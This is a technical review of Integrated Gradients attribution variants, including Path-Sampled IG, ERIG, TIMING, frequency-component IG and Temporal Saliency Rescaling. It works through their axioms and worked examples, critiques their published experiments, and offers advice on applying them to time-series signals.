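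Spectral IG remains linear and keeps the dummy property, since its path depends only on the input and baseline. Kim and colleagues also prove a kind of symmetry in which flipping an image flips its attribution map, provided that flipping never changes the model's output. The original symmetry axiom concerns two interchangeable features, and Spectral IG can violate it. In the example, lead A's two readings are equal in the input and the baseline, but they reach 0.72 and 1.17 along the path, so they can get different attributions even if they are interchangeable in the model.

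### Path-Sampled IG

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, from April 2026, keeps the straight path but averages the IG maps for many baselines along it. A baseline 30% of the way to the input collects gradients only from the remaining 70%. The gradient at point $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline that lies before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and the average reduces to a single integral:

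$$\mathrm{PS}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

This requires computing no more gradients than IG. The paper models the noise in the gradients as white noise along the path. Under this model, it proves that the new weights cut the variance of each attribution to a third of IG's, because $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$.

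The proof is correct, but the weights shrink the attribution as well as the noise. If the true derivative is constant along the path, the attribution is halved, because $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its original value, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.5/0.58, or 87% of what it was. Doubling the map to restore its size would make the variance a third larger than IG's. Multiplying an ordinary IG map by 0.58 also cuts its variance to a third, but leaves its signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

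The paper's experiment doesn't address this. It adds white noise to the gradients of three formulas with three variables each, and the variance falls to between 33% and 34% of IG's. It reports only the variances and not the sizes of the attributions, but these are easy to work out for a baseline of zeros and an input of ones:

| Formula | Share of the attribution that remains | Signal relative to noise, compared with IG |
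|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | ½ | 87% |
| $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 + x_3^2$ | ⅔ | 115% |
| S-shaped curve, steepest halfway | ½ | 87% |

The method helps with the quadratic because the function's gradient grows towards the input, where the weights are largest. It hurts when a network saturates early. If the derivative is constant over the first fifth of the path and zero afterwards, only a tenth of the attribution remains, and the signal relative to the noise falls to 17%. The method gives most weight to the flat stretch, which Miglani and colleagues found to be the noisier part.

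The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, its average along the path is 0.75, so the attribution is 0.25 rather than 1. The sensitivity axiom can also fail. For $f = 3x^2 - 4x$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the output changes from 0 to −1. The average output along the path is also −1, so the only feature gets an attribution of zero.

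### Entropy-Regularized IG

Myana and colleagues published Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG) in November 2026. Like IDGI, it divides the output change of each step among the features, but it uses softmax weights over the squared gradients:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}, \qquad \mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f_k .$$

These weights have the highest entropy, meaning they are as even as possible, among all weights for which the weighted average of $g_i^2$ reaches a chosen threshold, which corresponds to the temperature $\tau$. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the largest gradients, and a high one makes the weights almost equal. Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$.

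They split the change in a map under slight input noise $\eta$ into two terms. The output may change by different amounts along the path, which they call the model response, and the gradients may change, which shifts the weights. Let $D$ be the length of the path. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the gradient by at most $K$, then for small $\eta$

$$\|\Delta\,\mathrm{ERIG}\| \;\le\; \Big(L + \tfrac{1}{2}KD\Big)\|\eta\| \;+\; \frac{L^2 K D}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\| .$$

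Only the bound for the shift in weights contains the temperature, and doubling $\tau$ halves that bound. With $L = K = D = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the two bounds are 1.5 and 0.17 times the size of the noise.

The experiments used six networks on ImageNet and five on photographs of pets. Compared with the next-best method each time, ERIG was on average about 24% better at localisation and 47 times more stable. Faithfulness hardly differed, with ERIG averaging 0.44% higher on ImageNet and 0.40% lower on the pets. The table shows the results for ResNet101 on ImageNet.

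| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 30.3 | 1.6 ms |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 88.4 | 31.7 ms |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.064 | 12.5 | 9.4 ms |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 18.7 | 1.9 ms |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.1 | 2.0 ms |

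The overlap score marks all pixels above a cut-off and averages the results over cut-offs from 5% to 95% of the map's range. IDGI scores badly because it produces a few extreme values, which stretch the range so far that most of the object falls below even the lowest cut-off.

### Why nearly equal weights look stable

If all weights were equal, the map would be constant and its shape perfectly stable, so we need to check how close ERIG comes to this case at $\tau = 3$.

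Myana and colleagues report that the weights are nearly even where the output is flat and about as concentrated as IDGI's where it changes fast. But their noise scores suggest a much more even map. On ResNet101, the score of 16.8 corresponds to random variation of about 0.000000004 between neighbouring pixels. If the 150,528 features of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph shared an output change of 1 equally, each would get 0.0000066, so the variation would be less than 0.1% of the average attribution.

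This would also explain why ERIG and IDGI have such similar insertion and deletion scores. When $\tau$ is large compared with the squared gradients, each weight is roughly $1/n$ plus a small amount that grows with $g_i^2$, so both methods rank the features mainly by squared gradient. Mixing 0.1% of an IDGI map with 99.9% of its average would give a similar result. The total and the ranking would stay the same, and the differences between features would shrink a thousandfold.

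The figure of 47 averages three stability measures, two of which don't correct for the size of the map. On those two, spreading a change in output evenly over 150,528 features, instead of putting it all on one, makes the change in the map 388 times smaller. On the third, which divides by the map's size, ERIG's average lead on ImageNet is about sevenfold, but on one pet network it did worse than IG, 26.0 against 10.2. The third measure still favors maps with a large constant part, because the constant adds to the map's size. Rank correlation would avoid this problem.

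The right temperature also depends on the units of the data. For $11x_1 - 9x_2$ at (1, 1), $\tau = 3$ gives almost all of the output of 2 to $x_1$. If the same readings are in centimetres instead of metres, the gradients are 100 times smaller and the map is about (1.001, 0.999). Anyone applying ERIG to a signal would have to choose a new temperature for each network and each way of scaling the data.

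### Credit for features the model ignores

ERIG is complete because the weights at each step sum to 1, but it lacks the dummy property. A feature with zero gradient still has $e^0 = 1$ in the numerator of its weight, so it gets a positive share. For the model $f = x_1$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), setting $\tau = 3$ gives 0.58 to $x_1$ and 0.42 to $x_2$, which the model never uses. On an EEG, an electrode that the network ignores would receive attribution at every time point.

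The same leakage fills the gaps in attribution at zero crossings. For the energy detector and the input (1, 0, −1, 0), IG and IDGI both give (1, 0, 1, 0), while ERIG gives about (0.66, 0.34, 0.66, 0.34). A filter fills these gaps by moving attribution to nearby time points, whereas ERIG would move it to any feature, however far away.

One of the paper's experiments seems to contradict this concern, but it would miss a small attribution to every ignored feature. The experiment uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which researchers can remove single parts, such as the beak, to find which parts a network ignores. ERIG was the best of six methods at not marking ignored parts as important, scoring 0.87 on ResNet-50 against 0.81 for IG. The benchmark counts a part as marked only if its share of the total attribution exceeds a cut-off tuned for each method.

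In an appendix, Myana and colleagues defend using weights that are never negative. They argue that attributions can still be negative because the output changes $\delta f_k$ have signs. If a feature has large weights mainly where the output falls, its attribution is negative. They add that IDGI has the same structure, and that the sign of a single gradient carries little information because it can flip from one point of the path to the next.

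They also tested a version that multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. Its overlap with the object rose on all six ImageNet networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. But its insertion and deletion scores were worse on every network, and so was its stability.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a negative attribution in ERIG doesn't mean what it means in IG. At each step, the attributions of all features have the sign of $\delta f_k$. If the output rises all the way from baseline to input, every attribution is positive, even for readings that lower the output. The signed version distinguishes these readings, and it restores the dummy property because a zero gradient has no sign. But its weights no longer sum to 1, so it doesn't satisfy completeness.

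### Choosing among them for a signal

The original papers for these methods include no results on heart, brain, machine or motion signals. The Blur IG paper seems to include a test on audio, but all the Blur IG results above come from images.

| Method | Attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus | Linear? | Dummy property? | Tested in its own paper on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | $f(x')$ | No | Yes | Photographs, retina scans |
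| Blur IG | Output for the blurred copy | Yes | Yes | Images, apparently audio |
| IDGI | Output at the start of the path | No | Yes | Images |
| Spectral IG | $f(x')$ | Yes | Yes | Images, some text |
| Path-Sampled IG | Average output along the path | Yes | Yes | Three formulas |
| ERIG | $f(x')$ | No | No | Images |

Blur IG seems like the most natural method to try first. Blurring along the time axis resembles the low-pass filters that engineers apply to recordings, so the points on the path should be less unusual as network inputs than half-moved samples are. Blur IG works on a single channel and keeps linearity and the dummy property. It won't help with every kind of noise, though. Blurring a pure rhythm only lowers its amplitude, so if the blur starts from a flat line at zero, Blur IG follows the same straight path as IG with a zero baseline and leaves the same gap at every zero crossing.

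## Variants built for time series: masked segments and frequency components

Most of the methods above come from research on images, but researchers have also adapted IG to time series. One variant keeps parts of the signal intact while the rest moves along the integration path, and another attributes the output to frequencies instead of time points. An older procedure scores time steps first, then channels.

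### What scaling the whole signal hides

With a zero baseline, the straight path only scales the recording, so a heartbeat's spike always comes at the same moment and stays several times as tall as the wave that follows. Jang and colleagues point out that IG therefore never measures how the model responds when the relations between time points are disrupted.

Suppose a model raises an alarm when the second of two readings exceeds the first:

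$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At the input (2, 1), the first reading is larger than the second, and it stays larger when both are scaled together. The output and its derivatives are therefore zero all along the path, so IG gives (0, 0). But setting only the first reading to zero raises the output to 1, so the first reading suppresses the alarm and the IG map doesn't show it.

### TIMING, step by step

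TIMING (Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients), which Jang and colleagues published in 2025, breaks these relations on purpose. A mask $M$ contains a 1 for every reading that moves and a 0 for every reading that keeps its real value. The path for one mask is

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids reading by reading. The method has three steps:

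1. Pick random segments of the recording, each in one channel, and keep them unchanged. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 samples.
2. Raise all other readings from zero to their real values. Each one gets its value times its average derivative along this path.
3. Repeat with new masks. The final attribution of a reading is its average over the masks in which it moved.

In the alarm example, a mask that holds the second reading fixed and moves the first lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the first reading gets an attribution of −1.

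A slightly larger example is the model $f = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4$, which responds when neighbouring readings are high together. For the input (1, 2, 2, 1), the output is 8. One mask holds the last two samples at their input values, so the path is $(\alpha, 2\alpha, 2, 1)$.

| Sample | Value | Under this mask | Average derivative | Attribution | Ordinary IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
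| 2 | 2 | Moves | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | Kept | – | None | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | Kept | – | None | 1 |

Sample 2 gets 5 instead of 3 because its neighbour, sample 3, has its full value from the start. The two attributions sum to 6, which is the output of 8 minus the 2 that the kept samples produce on their own.

The mirror-image mask gives 5 to sample 3 and 1 to sample 4. If these were the only two masks, the final map would be (1, 5, 5, 1). This map sums to 12 but the output is 8, so completeness does not hold.

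Computing a full path for each of 50 masks, with 50 points per path, would take 2,500 gradients. Jang and colleagues prove that the order of averaging over masks and integrating along the path doesn't matter. They therefore draw a new mask at every point of a single path, which takes 50 gradients. On hospital data, this took 0.04 seconds per patient. Because the masks are random, two runs on the same recording give slightly different maps.

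A new implementation has to divide each reading's summed gradients by the number of path points at which the reading moved. The published pseudocode miscounts these points where segments overlap, because it subtracts a kept reading once for every segment that covers it.

### What TIMING keeps and what it gives up

Jang and colleagues prove that their method satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance, and they acknowledge that it doesn't satisfy completeness. It also satisfies linearity, because the masks don't depend on the model, and the dummy property, because the derivative with respect to a reading that doesn't affect the output is always zero.

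Without a fixed total, one can no longer use the completeness check to tell whether the path has enough points, though one can still run the check on a path with a single fixed mask.

TIMING does not smooth attributions, and like other changes of path it leaves the jagged map of $11x_1 - 9x_2$ unchanged. Jang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the kept segments bring the path closer to real recordings. But near the start of the path, each kept segment sits in an almost flat line with a sharp step at each end, which is not a realistic signal either.

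### How much better than IG?

The main experiments used a small recurrent network and six real or realistic datasets. The table gives cumulative prediction difference (CPD) scores with 10% of the readings replaced by zeros. Higher is better, and the margins are standard errors over five repetitions.

| Task | Time steps × channels | IG | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 48 × 32 | 0.549 ± 0.039 | 0.597 ± 0.037 |
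| Physical activities | 600 × 17 | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.602 ± 0.033 |
| Faults in simulated boilers | 36 × 20 | 0.752 ± 0.013 | 1.578 ± 0.085 |
| Epileptic seizures in EEGs | 178 × 1 | 0.054 ± 0.004 | 0.060 ± 0.005 |
| Faults in wafer production | 152 × 1 | 0.500 ± 0.017 | 0.674 ± 0.014 |
| Power use of two freezers | 301 × 1 | 0.405 ± 0.111 | 0.409 ± 0.109 |

TIMING scored higher than IG in every comparison, but only the boiler and wafer differences are clearly outside the margins of error. In the paper's headline comparison, on hospital deaths with 50 readings removed, TIMING scored 0.366 and IG 0.342, a difference barely larger than the standard error of each score (0.021). Both methods explained the same networks, so the difference within each repetition would be more informative, but the paper reports only the averages.

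To test whether the segments matter, Jang and colleagues also kept single readings at random instead. This scored between 0.350 and 0.354 on the same test, so roughly half of the gain came from random masking itself and half from using segments. When they replaced readings with averages instead of zeros, the scores were 0.172 for IG, 0.174 to 0.175 for random readings and 0.177 for TIMING, with standard errors of 0.011. Most of the advantage therefore appears only when the replacement value matches TIMING's own baseline.

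On artificial data where the informative readings were known, TIMING hardly differed from IG. Its precision score was 0.926 against IG's 0.918, and its recall score was 0.434 against 0.433.

The choice of test also matters. CPD removes readings from the complete recording, and TIMING measures nearly the same thing because it computes each attribution while much of the recording is still in place.

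Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *What Places an Action Boundary?*, provide some outside evidence for this explanation. They tested attribution methods on two networks that find actions in videos and estimate when each action starts and ends. The inputs were sequences of video features rather than sensor readings. For the start and end times, TIMING predicted the effect of removing a stretch of video better than IG did in all four combinations of network and dataset. But in three of the four, it was worse than IG at predicting the effect of restoring a stretch when the rest of the video had been replaced.

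TIMING did worse than IG on every measure for the class of the action. On kitchen videos, deleting the top-ranked steps lowered one network's class score by an average of 35% with TIMING's ranking and 50% with IG's. TIMING's default settings partly explain this. The kept segments covered so much of the kitchen videos, whose median length was 417 steps, that on average 36% of the steps never changed and got an attribution of zero.

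This problem would be worse on short single-channel signals. With the default segments, a reading in the middle of a 178-sample recording would move at about one path point in 70,000. Anyone using TIMING should therefore use fewer or shorter segments, so that every reading moves at a reasonable share of the path points.

Lan and colleagues propose an alternative that restores the time steps in 32 random orders, integrates gradients along each order, and averages the maps. It keeps completeness for class scores because every path runs from the full baseline to the full input. The random orders also allow each step's contribution to be measured both with and without its neighbours. The method beat IG on every measure, but it needs 101 gradients per order, or over 3,000 per map, unless running the model step by step is faster.

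### Attributing to frequencies instead of time points

A network that recognises a rhythm may not depend on any particular moment. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, therefore apply IG to the components of a signal. They choose a transform $T$ that turns the recording $x$ into components $z = T(x)$ and has an inverse that turns them back. The Fourier transform, for example, splits a signal into sine waves of different frequencies. The attribution of component $k$ is

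$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (z_k - z'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(T^{-1}(z' + \alpha(z - z'))\big)}{\partial z_k}\, d\alpha .$$

This is ordinary IG for a model that first converts the components back into a signal, so completeness holds for the components. Fourier components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues treat the real and imaginary parts as two features and add their attributions.

For a linear transform such as Fourier, the path contains exactly the same signals as before, and only the division of the output changes. Let $c_k(t)$ be the waveform of component $k$ and $\bar g_t$ the average derivative for time point $t$ along the path. With a zero baseline,

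$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_t c_k(t)\, \bar g_t .$$

The energy detector $\sum_t x_t^2$ shows what this does to a jagged map. For the wave (1, 0, −1, 0), the map over time was (1, 0, 1, 0). Four samples can hold waves with zero, one or two cycles, and the attributions to these three components are (0, 2, 0). Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle moves the gaps in the map over time but doesn't change the frequency map. Some software splits the one-cycle component into two mirrored coefficients, and each then gets 1.

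The effect is larger on longer signals. A wave of 10 cycles per second, sampled 100 times per second for one second, has 20 gaps in its attribution map over time. Its frequency map has a single attribution of 50, at 10 cycles per second.

Opposite weights on neighbouring samples can also disappear from the frequency map. For $11x_1 - 9x_2$ at (1, 1), the jagged attributions (11, −9) become 2 for the constant component and 0 for the alternating one. This is correct, because the recording has no alternation and its constant level produces the entire output. But the map doesn't show that the model would respond strongly if the two readings differed.

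The transform can also make a clean map messy. If the model is $f = x_1$ and the input is the spike (1, 0, 0, 0), the map over time has a single attribution of 1. The map over frequency is (¼, ½, ¼), because a spike contains every frequency. The path is still the straight line, so the alarm example still gets zero attribution everywhere.

### Experiments with frequencies and other components

Kechris and colleagues first built a small network by hand, with one filter for slow waves and one for fast waves, and gave it cosine waves of about one or four cycles per second. IG over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which explained little. IG over frequency assigned attribution only to the wave's own frequency, in proportion to the wave's amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency.

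They then explained a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. In an example where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the attribution fell on the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, with an error of 27 beats per minute, it fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. This could help an engineer recognise estimates that come from arm movements.

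Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the heart rate estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by only 10, and deleting random frequencies changed it by 9. But a heart signal has most of its power in a few frequencies, and removing one of them alters the whole recording. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the most power would have been a better control than deleting random ones.

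Independent component analysis (ICA) separates the mixed signals from electrodes into statistically independent sources, and Integrated Gradients can then attribute a network's output to those sources. In one recording, tested with a network that detects epileptic seizures, the source with most of the seizure activity got the highest attribution, and sources with muscle noise got none. Keeping only the top source changed the seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

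Kechris and colleagues also compared the CPD scores of frequency attribution and TIMING on five of TIMING's datasets. When zeros replaced the deleted values, frequency attribution scored higher on three datasets, for example 0.144 against 0.060 on seizures, and lower on two. These scores are not directly comparable, because deleting a frequency disturbs every time point, while deleting a reading disturbs only one. Each ranking would need to be compared with a random ranking of the same kind of component.

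*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes methods that mask parts of the input as dominant in research on time series, and these methods can also mask frequencies. One of them, FreqRISE, scored 0.104 for faithfulness (lower is better) on recordings of spoken digits when it masked frequencies within short stretches of time. Kechris and colleagues' method scored 0.099 on the same task.

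An ordinary Fourier transform covers the whole window, so its map doesn't show when a rhythm occurred. Short-time Fourier and wavelet transforms recover some of this timing. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a clean but misleading map.

### First the time, then the channel

Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) is older than both methods. Ismail and colleagues proposed it in their 2020 benchmark because maps often highlighted almost every channel at the right time steps. TSR works on top of any attribution method:

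1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in it. The sum is the score of that time step.
2. At time steps whose score exceeds a threshold, do the same for one channel at a time.
3. Multiply the time score by the channel score.

For a convolutional network, TSR raised the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one artificial dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Ismail and colleagues also show example IG maps that TSR improved. TSR did not help SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP, probably because both add random noise, so their maps change even when the masked reading is irrelevant. TIMING's random masks could cause the same problem unless every run uses the same masks.

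TSR does not preserve completeness or the signs of the attributions. On a single-channel signal, its second step adds nothing because there is only one channel to choose from.

TSR also takes a lot of computation. For the window of 150 time steps and 37 channels from the start of this report, TSR needs 5,700 maps without a threshold, or 705 if only 10% of the time steps pass one. *WinTSR* (2024) measured running times of 176 to 725 minutes for TSR with IG on three networks, while the other methods it compared took less than eight minutes.

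A version that needs less computation scores each time step and each channel only once, which takes 187 maps for the same window. But like the maps pooled to one value per time point and one per channel, it cannot show which channel mattered at which time.

### Matching the variant to the question

| Method | Question | Attributions sum to | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | Which segment matters while other parts of the signal stay intact? | No fixed total | About the same as IG |
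| IG over components | Which rhythm or source produced the output? | $f(x) - f(x')$ | IG plus an inverse transform at each step |
| TSR | Which time matters, and then which channel? | No fixed total | Hundreds or thousands of maps |

TIMING suits a question about a single event, such as a premature heartbeat among normal ones. It still gives one number per reading, so the user has to add up the attributions within each segment. Attribution to frequencies is better for a brain rhythm or a vibrating machine, and it is the only one of the three methods that keeps completeness. TSR is worth its running time mainly when an engineer knows roughly when a machine failed and needs to find which sensor showed the failure.

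None of the three original papers measured whether retrained networks give similar maps. Frequency maps might agree more closely across networks than time maps do if the networks use the same rhythm but weight neighbouring samples differently. One can test this without computing new gradients by applying the formula with $c_k(t)$ and $\bar g_t$ to the average gradients saved from each network's IG map.
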